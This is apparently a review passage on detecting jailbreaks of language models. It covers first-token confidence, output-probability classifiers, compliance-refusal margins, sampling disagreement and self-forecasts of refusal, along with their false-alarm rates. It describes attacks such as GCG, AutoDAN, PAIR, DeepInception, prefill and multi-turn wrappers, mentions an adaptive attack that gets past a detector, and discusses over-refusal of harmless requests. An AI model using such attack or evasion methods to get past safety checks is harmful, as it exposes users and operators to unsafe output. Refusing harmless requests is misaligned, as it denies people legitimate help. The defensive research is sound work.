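Chen and colleagues built a detector called Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), which flags a prompt if the model's first-token confidence falls below a threshold. The model already computes this confidence, so FJD adds almost no processing time. A set of harmless prompts took 396 seconds to process with FJD and 394 seconds without it.

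An attack might lower a model's confidence in its first words for two reasons. A safety-trained model may keep some probability on refusing even while it complies, which leaves less for the compliant opening. Jailbreaks are also unlike the model's training data, and unfamiliar text can make its predictions less certain. Only the first reason involves a conflict over whether to comply, but either could produce a low confidence score.

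Llama models are often almost certain of the first token whatever the prompt, which leaves little room for a difference. FJD therefore divides the scores by a temperature T before it applies softmax. If gⱼ is the gap between the highest score and the score of token j, then:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ / T))

The sum covers every token except the top one. It explains why raising the temperature changes which of the two cases in Chen and colleagues' toy example has higher confidence. In the first case, scores of 10, 9 and 1 have gaps of 1 and 9 from the top score. In the second, scores of 10, 8 and 8 have two gaps of 2. At a temperature of 1, the sums are 0.37 and 0.27, so the model is more confident in the second case. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.74, so it is more confident in the first. A higher temperature gives more weight to tokens that score well below the top one,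 so confidence falls more on a prompt with several fairly likely openings than on a prompt with one close alternative.

Chen and colleagues argue that jailbreaks tend to produce several fairly likely openings. They tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and kept the one that worked best on their training data. The temperature affects only the detector's score, not the model's answer.

FJD also starts every prompt with a short sentence, such as "You are a good Assistant." The table gives the AUROC with and without this sentence, treating low confidence as the sign of an attack. Both versions use the temperature. The Cipher attack puts the request into a code.

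| Model | AutoDAN, without | AutoDAN, with | GCG, without | GCG, with | Cipher, without | Cipher, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.887 | 0.958 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.990 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.890 | 0.921 | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.171 | 0.796 | 0.030 | 0.725 | 0.797 | 0.863 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 | 0.937 | 0.520 | 0.783 | 0.303 | 0.888 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.708 | 0.895 | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.491 | 0.830 |
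| Guanaco 13B | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.632 | 0.712 | 0.472 | 0.822 |

On Llama 2, confidence alone was a good detector of all three attacks. On Vicuna 13B, AutoDAN attacks made the model more confident than harmless prompts did, and the added sentence raised the AUROC from 0.047 to 0.937.

The attack method may explain Vicuna's high first-token confidence. GCG and AutoDAN search for prompts that make a compliant opening as likely as possible, so a more successful search produces higher first-token confidence. Vicuna's weak safety training probably makes this search easy. On Llama 2, which is harder to attack, the search may end with a prompt that works but produces lower confidence.

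Reversing the rule on Vicuna would make confidence alone a better detector than the full method. Its AUROC would be 0.953, compared with 0.937 for the full method, under AutoDAN on Vicuna 13B, and 0.970, compared with 0.725, under GCG on Vicuna 7B. But an operator could not rely on the reversed rule, because the right direction depends on the attack as well as the model. On Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN and GCG raised confidence above the level for harmless prompts, while Cipher lowered it.

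### What the added sentence does

Most of FJD's improvement comes from the added sentence. On Vicuna 7B under AutoDAN, the AUROC was 0.162 with neither change, 0.171 with the temperature alone, 0.786 with the sentence alone and 0.796 with both. The temperature mattered more under Cipher, where it alone raised the same model's AUROC from 0.640 to 0.797. But it added almost nothing under either attack when the sentence was also used.

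Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's attention. They estimated how much each part of the input influenced Vicuna 7B's first token and found that the added sentence had more influence in harmless prompts than in jailbreaks. They conclude that the added sentence makes the model more confident about harmless prompts, but that a jailbreak's own text largely outweighs it.

If that is right, FJD mainly detects prompts that dominate the model's attention rather than doubt about complying. The choice of added sentence also made little difference. On Llama 2 7B under AutoDAN, the AUROC was 0.962 with a sentence asking for responses that promote safety, 0.961 with "Let's think step by step." and 0.887 with no added sentence. If a conflict over safety produced the signal, the safety sentence should have helped more than the other one.

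The sentence can also make detection worse. AdvPrompter is an attack that uses one language model to add readable text to a harmful request sent to another. Confidence alone detected this attack with an AUROC of 0.902 on Vicuna 13B, and adding the sentence lowered this to 0.722.

In a further version, Chen and colleagues replaced the sentence with a learned string of numbers that the model processes as if it were text. Training adjusted these numbers to make one first token very likely for harmless prompts and to spread probability as evenly as possible across first tokens for jailbreaks. On Vicuna 7B, this raised the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.997 for AutoDAN, which was in the training data, and from 0.863 to 0.931 for Cipher, which was not. Low confidence on jailbreaks is then partly a result of this training, so it is even weaker evidence of the model's original uncertainty.

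Even a high AUROC can come with many false alarms. On Vicuna 13B, the full method caught 95% of AutoDAN attacks and flagged 12% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna 7B, it caught 68% and flagged 23%. The harmless prompts were ordinary, such as conversations with GPT-4 and reasoning problems, so these rates don't measure false alarms on harmless requests in unusual wrappers. An attacker who has access to the model and knows the method can also defeat it.

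All six models in the table are old, dating from 2023. Academic groups built two of them, Vicuna and Guanaco, by training Meta's Llama models further. Chen and colleagues also tried attacks developed on three of the six against Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT 3.5, where FJD's AUROC ranged from 0.877 to 0.955, but later generations have long since replaced those two as well. Chen and colleagues caution that the effect on confidence varies between architectures and versions. Its direction already differed between Llama 2 and Vicuna, so results from either are a poor guide to a current model.

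### A classifier trained on the first five tokens

A detector can learn from examples how attacks affect each model's confidence, rather than assuming that they lower it. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* introduces one such detector, SPD. For each of the first five tokens, it records the 50 highest probabilities as negative logarithms, which gives 250 numbers per prompt. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then learns to separate attacks from ordinary prompts using these numbers.

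The GPT models' interfaces return only the five most likely tokens at each step, so for these models SPD used five probabilities at each of the first 25 positions. The table shows the share of attacks SPD caught and the share of ordinary prompts it flagged.

| Model | GCG caught | AutoDAN caught | PAIR caught | Everyday instructions flagged | Reading questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 100% | – | 0.3% | 0% |
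| Vicuna 13B | 99.0% | 95.8% | 79.3% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.0% | 98.0% | – | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 60.0% | 100% | – | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.3% | – | 71.0% | 16.5% | 10.8% |

PAIR is an attack in which another language model rewrites the request until the target model complies. SPD also caught 84% of 25 persuasion-based attacks on Vicuna. The GPT-4 results come from only 40 attacks, and the classifier for that model learned from 15.

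SPD caught nearly 96% of AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna 13B, where first-token confidence had failed badly. The opening probabilities therefore contain plenty of information about whether a prompt is an attack, even when low confidence doesn't indicate one. SPD can learn to flag unusually high confidence on one model and unusually low confidence on another.

This flexibility also makes the results weaker evidence that a model is unsure about complying. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* starts from the idea that a harmless prompt usually leaves one or two likely first tokens while an attack leaves more, but the classifier can use any regularity in the 250 numbers, including traces of a particular wrapper. Such traces probably exist, since earlier researchers had reconstructed a model's input from its output probabilities. All the attacks in the experiment had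 succeeded, so the results can't show whether SPD would score failed attacks lower.

The lower detection rates for PAIR fit the idea that SPD partly recognizes wrappers. PAIR writes each attack in ordinary language and varies the approach, so its prompts have less in common with each other than AutoDAN prompts do. The Vicuna classifier was trained on nearly as many PAIR examples as GCG examples, so a shortage of examples does not obviously explain the lower rates.

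### Comparing words of compliance with words of refusal

Confidence depends only on how a model spreads its probability over the possible first words, whatever those words are. If a model gives "Sure" 45%, "Here" 45% and "I" 10%, its confidence is only 0.45, although it will almost certainly comply. If it gives "I" 95% because it is about to write "I can't help with that", its confidence is 0.95.

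Park and colleagues measure the balance between the two kinds of answer directly, in a method they call Temporal Logit Observability. They drew up a list of 21 compliance words and phrases, such as "Sure", "Here's" and "Step 1", and a list of 26 for refusal, such as "I can't", "Sorry" and "illegal". At each step t, a program takes the ten highest scores from each list and computes the compliance-refusal margin:

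Sₜ = mean of the ten compliance scores − mean of the ten refusal scores

With three scores per list instead of ten, compliance scores of 18, 16 and 14 and refusal scores of 15, 12 and 9 would give a margin of 16 − 12 = 4. Softmax turns a difference between scores into a ratio of probabilities, so a margin of 4 means that the compliance words are typically about 55 (e⁴) times as likely as the refusal words, regardless of the scores for the rest of the vocabulary.

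S₀ is the margin at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The crossing time is the first step of the answer at which the margin falls below zero. If the margins are 3.1, 1.4 and −0.6 at the first three steps, the crossing time is 3. Answers whose margin never falls below zero count as crossing later than all the others.

Park and colleagues describe a margin below zero as "refusal-dominant", but their averages suggest that zero is not a natural dividing line. The average S₀ for harmful requests was positive in all twelve pairings of a model with an attack, including those in which 95% of attempts failed. For one attack on Mistral it was 4.5, although only 3 of the 60 attempts succeeded.

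The word lists add to the problem. The program splits phrases into tokens and ignores their order, so "I can't" puts the common word "I" on the refusal list. Most of the listed tokens are also very unlikely at any given step. On Llama 3.1 8B, an average of only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens were among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. If the model were reciting the librarian's novel, the next word might be nearly certain but on neither list, so the margin would depend entirely on words the model was not about to write.

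This also limits where the method can run, because many commercial interfaces reveal only a few of the most likely tokens at each step. When Park and colleagues computed the margin from only the top 20 tokens, its correlation with the full margin was between −0.12 and −0.01, which made it useless as a substitute.

### Do successful attacks look different from failed ones?

Park and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones, which the tests of FJD and SPD did not do. They also used somewhat newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They attacked these models with GCG, with a story-based method called DeepInception, and with a four-turn conversation whose first three turns make the harmful request seem normal. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified each of the 720 attempts as a success or failure.

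The pooled AUROC of 0.784 for the crossing time depends on these judgments. With two other judges, it was 0.734 and 0.804.

Pooling the two attacks can make such a figure misleadingly high. DeepInception succeeded in 58% of attempts and the four-turn conversation in 17%. If DeepInception's format also delays the crossing, a late crossing will predict success in the pooled data even if it doesn't predict success within either attack.

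The results for single pairings suggest that this happened to some extent. The crossing time beat the keyword search on the pooled data, but within pairings the keyword search had the higher average AUROC, 0.702 against 0.679. On Qwen under GCG, the keyword search scored only slightly higher than the crossing time, 0.540 against 0.519. Even these averages may overstate how well the signals work, because Park and colleagues oriented the values for each pairing so that higher always means better separation. A signal that ran in the wrong direction on one model would therefore look modestly successful.

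Three of the pairings had five or fewer successful attacks, which makes their AUROCs unreliable. In the other nine, the averages are almost the same for every measure:

| Measure | Average AUROC in nine pairings |
|---|---|
| Margin before the first token | 0.65 |
| Average margin over the first five tokens | 0.67 |
| Crossing time | 0.66 |
| Keyword search | 0.66 |

The first row is the most interesting because the model has not yet begun to refuse at that point. The balance between compliance and refusal words at the end of the prompt only weakly predicts what the model will do. The keyword search performs no better, even though it uses the text of the answer. One reason may be that a failed attack often ends without a plain refusal. Park and colleagues note that answers to DeepInception often contain no standard refusal words, and a model can defeat that attack by telling a harmless story.

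They conclude that their measure is more than a detector of refusal words. One piece of evidence for this is a 13-feature classifier based on the margin over the whole answer, which reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826, but that figure has the same weakness as the other pooled ones. It is also unclear whether the margin is better than entropy. On 60 attempted attacks against Llama, the AUROC was 0.932 for the average margin and 0.898 for entropy, but few attacks succeeded, so the difference means little.

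The margin may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better than it predicts whether the model will comply. For each pairing, Park and colleagues also ran 60 harmless requests in the same wrapper. On Qwen under GCG, the average S₀ was 12.8 for the harmless requests and 7.1 for the harmful ones. Successful attacks averaged about 7.2, almost the same as harmful requests in general, so S₀ did not indicate whether the model would comply.

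Even that difference nearly disappeared on Mistral under DeepInception, where the average S₀ was 3.04 for harmful requests and 3.10 for harmless ones, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. DeepInception's story seems to have made harmful requests look much like harmless ones by this measure.

### Stopping an answer early

Park and colleagues' rule stops an answer and substitutes a standard refusal if the margin has not fallen below zero within five tokens. The rule treats a lack of hesitation, rather than hesitation, as the warning sign. They offer it as a test of the measure, not as a complete defense.

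The rule reduced the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but its effect varied widely by attack. It stopped 131 of the 139 successful DeepInception attacks and 60 of the 105 successful GCG attacks, but none of the 41 successful four-turn attacks. In all 41, the margin fell below zero within five tokens, and the model still gave the harmful answer.

The rule can sharply reduce successful attacks without detecting harmful compliance, since halting every answer would reduce them to zero. On Qwen under GCG, it cut successful attacks from 46 to 5, although the crossing time hardly differed between successful and failed attacks. It probably halted most of the failed attacks too.

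The main test of the rule is therefore how it treats harmless answers, and the results are puzzling. When a model answers an ordinary question, nothing should push it towards refusing, so its margin should stay above zero and the rule should halt the answer. Yet Park and colleagues report that the rule halted none of the plain harmless queries. In the appendix that defines the rule, they attribute this result to "a separate check", but they don't describe the check or explain why the answers were not halted.

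One possible explanation is that the margin often falls below zero in ordinary text. Once an answer is under way, words like "Sure" and "Certainly" are no longer likely, while the refusal list contains common tokens such as "I". Harmless requests in GCG format fit this explanation, since the average margin over their answers was negative on three of the four models. If this explanation is right, the rule spares plain harmless answers for a reason unrelated to refusal, and a model with a different writing style might lose that protection. Alternatively, the separate check may have used an additional condition. Either way, the 0% figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

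The rule halted 46.0% of the harmless requests placed in attack wrappers, so the margin must have crossed zero within five tokens for the other 54%. Unless the models were refusing more than half of these harmless requests, an early crossing is a poor predictor of refusal.

The stricter version of the rule adds a gate, which allows it to halt an answer only if S₀ is below 6.3. The idea is that harmful requests tend to have a lower margin before the first token. Overall, the gate reduces false alarms at the cost of stopping fewer attacks, but the trade-off differed sharply between models:

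| Model | Reduction in attack success, original | Reduction, with gate | Wrapped harmless requests halted, original | Halted, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 points | 14.4 points | 52.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.0 points | 10.6 points | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6 points | 16.1 points | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8 points | 27.8 points | 45.6% | 44.4% |

The gate had almost no effect on Mistral, because the average S₀ for wrapped harmless requests was between 3.1 and 5.3, below the threshold. On Qwen, the averages for harmful requests were between 7.1 and 12.0, above the threshold, so the gate let many attacks through along with the harmless requests. Because the scores have a different scale on each model, a single threshold cannot suit them all. The gate worked best on Llama, where it kept about four fifths of the original reduction in successful attacks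 and cut false alarms on wrapped requests from 52.8% to 6.1%.

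## Disagreement between samples and the model's forecast of its own refusal

The compliance-refusal margin estimates the balance between helping and refusing from a single run. A more direct method is to send the model the same prompt several times, at a temperature above zero, and count the refusals. If r is the share of answers that refuse, the disagreement between samples is the binary entropy:

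H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂ (1 − r)

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when the refusal rate is 50%. It is 0.47 bits at 10% (0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15) and 0 bits at 0%. The request for copyrighted material that got 2 refusals in Larsen's 20 runs therefore scores 0.47 bits, although the other 18 responses gave at least some of the help requested.

Disagreement between samples peaks at the boundary between refusing and complying, and disappears when the model always complies. An attack that gradually reduces a model's refusals will first raise disagreement and then lower it. *Furina* (Wu, Zhang and Gao, 2026) rewrote harmful requests in stages and found that samples often disagreed most in meaning partway through, while compliance was still rising.

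Entropy is 0.47 bits at refusal rates of both 10% and 90%, so it can't distinguish a model that nearly always refuses from one that nearly always complies. The refusal rate can, so it is more useful to an operator, but estimating it takes many samples. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of seeing no refusals is 59% with five samples and 35% with ten (0.9¹⁰).

### How often models change their answer

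Larsen calculated flip rates of 18% to 28% by pooling runs at four temperatures, which mixes the effect of temperature with the effect of chance. Larsen also compared the five runs at each temperature separately, and the table shows the share of the 876 harmful requests whose outcome changed at least once in those five runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
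| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Some answers flipped even at temperature 0, where greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of greedy responses repeated exactly. The usual cause, which the paper describes, is that a server processes prompts in batches, and the makeup of a batch slightly changes how the computer rounds its sums. If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

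Some flips come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Larsen used to classify the responses. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but for 9 of those requests the judge did not classify all five the same way. The three-way classification also adds flips between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, the flip rate over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8%.

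Larsen then tested how well one response represents a model's usual behavior, using only Llama 3.1 8B. A single response matched the majority of the five runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly inflated because the single response is one of the five. When Larsen pooled all temperatures, one response matched the majority of 20 for 92.5% of requests, three responses did for 95.1%, and ten did for 97.8%.

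An operator who wants consistent refusals has a reason to run the model at temperature 0, but doing so removes most of the disagreement between samples. To use that disagreement as a signal, the operator would have to draw extra samples at a higher temperature.

The disagreement was concentrated in a few kinds of request. Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's 20 responses that fall into the most common category. It averaged 0.990 for requests about self-harm and 0.862 for hacking, but only 0.568 for the 112 requests about copyright. Responses to requests containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" were somewhat more stable than others. This fits the idea that responses vary more when it is debatable whether a request is harmful. Disagreement would therefore flag the librarian's chapter much more readily than a request for a weapon.

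In every model, responses were less stable for requests with more compliance, with rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70. Larsen concludes that models are less consistent on borderline requests, but the correlation is partly arithmetic. These models refused 79% to 93% of the time, so for most requests full agreement between samples meant full refusal, and any compliance lowered the stability index. When a jailbreak succeeds, the model complies in most samples, so more compliance means more agreement.

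Wavering matters for safety whether or not it works as a signal, because an attacker can ask again. Larsen estimates that the median attacker would need two attempts, among the 454 model-request pairs in which the model had fully complied at least once. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports a similar problem in tool-using agents, where repeating a task exposed more unsafe outcomes for every model tested.

The apparent size of the risk depends on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that sent each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times. A keyword search found at least one answer without a refusal phrase for every request, but a stricter judge found a success for only half of the requests. Some of the answers without refusal phrases were incoherent. A detector that counts refusal phrases would make the same mistake and record incoherent answers as disagreement between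 samples.

### Refusing by majority vote

The simplest rule based on repeated sampling is to refuse a prompt if most of the sampled answers are refusals. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses this rule as the first step of a jailbreak detector. The detector draws ten answers at temperature 0.6, searches them for refusal phrases, and rejects the prompt if more than half contain one.

The test of the rule used six attacks, with 100 harmful requests each. With the rule, Llama 2 7B refused 69.8% of the jailbreaks and 1.2% of ordinary user queries, while Vicuna 7B refused only 29.6% of the jailbreaks. Without any defense, the attacks succeeded on Vicuna 76.7% of the time, so it already refused about 23%. Sampling nine extra answers per prompt raised its refusal rate by about six percentage points, because most of the jailbreaks that worked on Vicuna worked in most samples.

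The second step of Gradient Cuff checks for prompts that the model answers but would refuse after a small change. It adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's words, draws ten more answers, and records how much the refusal rate changes. It repeats this with ten different samples of noise and combines the changes to estimate how steeply the refusal rate varies around the prompt, treating a steep slope as a sign of attack. With both steps, the detector refused 88.3% of jailbreaks and 2.2% of ordinary queries on Llama 2, and 74.3% and 3.4% on Vicuna.

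This step probably still measures disagreement between samples in part. With ten samples, one answer that flips by chance changes the refusal rate by 0.1. The program divides this by a step size of 0.02, so a single flip counts as a slope of 5. Even if the noise has no effect, a prompt that the model refuses 40% of the time will produce such flips, while a prompt that it always answers will produce none.

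The results suggest that many successful jailbreaks leave a model close to refusing, but they don't show that a conflict over harm is the cause. An automated attack may depend on an exact string of characters, in which case almost any disturbance will break it. Hu and colleagues took their harmless queries from ordinary chats, so their experiments don't show how often the detector would flag harmless requests wrapped in attack prompts. The detector also needs up to 110 answers for each prompt. When Hu and colleagues adapted PAIR to get around the detector, the defended Vicuna refused 35.6% of PAIR's attacks, down from 69.4%.

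### Semantic entropy

A refusal count reduces each answer to one of two outcomes. Semantic entropy applies the same idea to meanings in general. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it to catch invented facts. Their program samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the share of answers in cluster c serves as its probability:

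H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

Suppose a model gives six refusals and four compliant answers, all worded differently. Entropy over exact texts is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If all the refusals share one meaning and all the compliant answers share another, semantic entropy is 0.97 bits, the binary entropy of a 60% refusal rate. Semantic entropy therefore excludes the variation in wording that complicates token entropy.

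On factual questions, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. But Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, where a model gives different answers when asked the same question twice. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. For the same reason, it would miss cases where a model consistently complies with harmful requests.

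Conversely, variation among compliant answers can raise semantic entropy. If the librarian story comes out differently in each of ten samples, every answer may form its own cluster, giving a semantic entropy of 3.32 bits even though the model complied all ten times. A harmless story that varied as much would give the same result.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a direct test on jailbreak detection. A system of AI agents designed, ran and wrote up the test almost entirely by itself. The hypothesis was that a jailbreak creates an internal conflict in the model, so its repeated answers to the same prompt would range from refusals to full compliance. The agents tested Llama and Qwen models on two benchmarks of harmful prompts and grouped answers by how similar their numerical representations were, instead of by whether they implied each other.

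Semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts and did worse than simpler measures of variation. The agents attributed 73% to 97% of the misses to a "Consistency Confound", in which the model refused every time in much the same words, so its entropy was low.

This result is less decisive than it looks because the test treated every harmful prompt as a positive case, whatever the model answered. An operator loses nothing if the detector misses a prompt that the model refuses every time. The remaining 3% to 27% of misses matter more because they could include prompts that the model consistently complied with. The published abstract does not report these prompts separately. The result still shows that semantic entropy is a poor detector of harmful prompts, and the agents also found it very sensitive to its settings.

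Comparing the answers with a fixed reference avoids the confound. *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a model's answers match the refusals expected of a safe model, so it can still detect consistent compliance. This method detects what the model did and makes little use of its uncertainty. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) avoids repeated sampling by training probes, inspired by semantic entropy, that need only one pass through the network.

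Disagreement over refusal also occurs with harmless requests. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) examines models that accept one wording of a harmless request and refuse a close paraphrase. Treating such disagreement as a reason to refuse would add to these false refusals.

### Asking a model to forecast its refusal

A system could ask the model once whether it expects to refuse, instead of sampling many answers. Gondil tested four models on 300 requests covering ten sensitive topics, with two paraphrases of each. The requests ranged over five levels, from safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands. Each model predicted whether it would refuse, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then answered the same request in a fresh context without the forecast.

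Accuracy is a crude way to score such forecasts, because a model can be wrong for two different reasons. It may be unable to distinguish the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, or it may distinguish them well but forecast refusal too readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. The hit rate is the share of refused requests for which the model had forecast refusal. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it had also forecast refusal. From these come two measures:

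d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. The first measure, d-prime, describes how well the model separates the two kinds of request, and a value of 0 means it does no better than guessing. The second, the criterion, describes the model's bias, and a negative value means it leans towards forecasting refusal.

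Suppose one model has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d-prime of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. Another has a hit rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 30%, which gives almost the same d-prime, 2.58, but a criterion of −0.76. If both models answer 80% of the requests, the first forecasts correctly 90% of the time and the second only 76%.

The table shows the results for the four models. The last two columns cover only forecasts made with the top confidence rating of 5.

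| Model | Correct | Calibration error (ECE) | d-prime | Criterion | Correct at top confidence | Share of forecasts at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 3.29 | −0.86 | 76.3% | 79.1% |

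Llama's low criterion reflects its bias towards forecasting refusal. It forecast refusal for about 31% of the requests that it nearly always answered. A system that refused whenever Llama forecast refusal would therefore reject that 31%.

The high accuracy of the Claude models is partly due to the choice of requests. Two thirds of the requests were safe, edgy or borderline, and the models almost never refused these. They refused 57% of the "likely harmful" requests. If they also refuse nearly all of the clearly harmful ones, a rule based only on the assigned level of harm would be correct about 93% of the time, as often as Sonnet 4.

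A model might forecast its own refusals well just by estimating how harmful a request is, without any special access to its own workings. Gondil calls the ability introspective but did not test whether one model could forecast another's refusals equally well.

### Forecasts near the boundary

The forecasts were least reliable for requests near the refusal boundary, where a refusal signal would be most useful. Gondil grouped requests by how often each model refused their three versions. Near the boundary, d-prime was between 0.5 and 2.1, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for clear cases. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 1.78 on requests the model consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered.

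Some of this loss follows from how the requests were grouped. Each request had three versions, each sampled once, and a boundary request is one where the model refused one or two of the three. A model that made the same forecast for all three versions could therefore be right about two at most, or 67%. GPT-5.2 was right 66% of the time on requests it usually answered and 69% on those it usually refused, about as well as if it had known only its usual behavior. The Claude models scored 75% to 79%, which suggests that they could partly anticipate how the wording would affect their decision.

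The same arithmetic undermines another of Gondil's conclusions. Three answers can't produce a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, yet Gondil takes the fact that almost no requests had rates in that range as evidence that models are rarely split between refusing and complying. Larsen ran each request 20 times, on smaller models, and found many in-between cases.

Forecast errors were most common on likely harmful requests. Sonnet 4's forecasts were wrong for 20.7% of these and 9.0% of the borderline ones. In 60 of its 63 errors, it forecast refusal and then answered. A system could treat this mismatch as a warning and withhold the answer. That might stop some harmful compliance, but it would also block borderline requests that Sonnet 4 almost always answers. GPT-5.2 would benefit less, because in 55 of its 100 errors it forecast compliance and then refused.

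### Using the confidence ratings

Gondil proposes trusting the forecasts that a model makes with top confidence and passing the rest to a human reviewer. This works well for Sonnet 4.5, which made 85% of its forecasts with top confidence and got 98.3% of those right. The figures in the table imply that about 80% of its other forecasts were correct, so reviewing that 15% of requests would cover roughly two thirds of the wrong forecasts.

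The method fails on the other developers' models. GPT-5.2 gave its top confidence rating to 87% of its forecasts, and those contained 80% of its errors. Reviewing the remaining 13% would catch only 20% of the errors, little more than the 13% expected from a random sample of the same size. Llama's most confident forecasts were 76.3% correct, and its overall accuracy of 80% implies that the rest were about 94% correct. Reviewing its less confident forecasts would therefore mean checking the ones more likely to be right.

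The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed. A model that predicts it will refuse may therefore still give some help.

A model's forecast of its own compliance can be accurate without giving a reason to refuse. If the model predicts with full confidence that it will comply with a harmful request, and then complies, the forecast is correct and well calibrated, but there is no uncertainty to warn the system.

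### Does the forecast survive a jailbreak?

Gondil tested only plain requests, not jailbreaks, and the developers of all four models have since released newer ones. A jailbreak's effect on the forecast probably depends on how the jailbreak works. If a story makes a request seem acceptable, the model may both forecast compliance and comply, so the forecast and the answer will agree. If an attack only forces the opening words of the answer, the model may still forecast refusal, and the mismatch between forecast and answer would expose the attack.

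The closest experiments test related abilities. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied attacks that write the beginning of the model's answer for it, as Kwon's did. Afterwards they asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model can see the harmful text when it answers this question, which should make the task easier than forecasting a refusal.

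The test covered ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and 1,085 harmful requests. Where the attack had changed a model's behavior, the model still described its response as intended 25.3% of the time on average. Qwen3 14B performed best, describing 12.7% of these responses as intended, compared with about 87% of those it had given without the attack. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little or no difference between the two kinds of response, and some described the responses changed by the attack as intended more often.

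Even the better figures don't establish that the question would make a good detector. The comparison covered only requests where the attack changed whether the model refused, so the responses without the attack were mostly refusals. A model might disclaim harmful text and claim a refusal as its own without recognizing any interference. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the refusal direction from six models, the gap between the two claim rates fell to nearly zero, which suggests that the answers depend heavily on the mechanism that produces refusals.

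The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. The three larger Qwen models almost always answered no to "Did anyone tamper with your response?", with or without an attack. Training models to answer the first question correctly improved their accuracy on it but not on the tampering question, and it made most of the models easier to attack.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, removed the safety training from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by changing the models' weights rather than by prompting. They asked the models how strongly a safe assistant should refuse each harmful request. Models that had learned to comply through rewards gave nearly the same ratings as the originals, although they complied with almost every request. Models trained to imitate harmful answers had largely lost this judgment.

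When Kabir and Tiganj told the reward-trained models to reflect on safety before answering, their average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. The judgment these models retained could therefore still affect their behavior when a prompt called for it. That judgment may not fully explain the drop, because the Llama model trained on harmful answers improved just as much, from 4.9 to 2.5, despite its poor ratings.

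## When the model registers harm but does not refuse

The models that Kabir and Tiganj trained with rewards still rated harmful requests as ones a safe assistant should refuse, but then complied with almost all of them. Other researchers look for the same mismatch inside the network by comparing a reading of how harmful the request is with a reading of whether the model is about to refuse.

### How to read harm from a hidden state

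Both readings come from the network's hidden states. To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on prompts labelled harmful or harmless and records the hidden state at one layer and one token of each. A program then searches for weights w and a constant b that bring the following score close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the harmless ones:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

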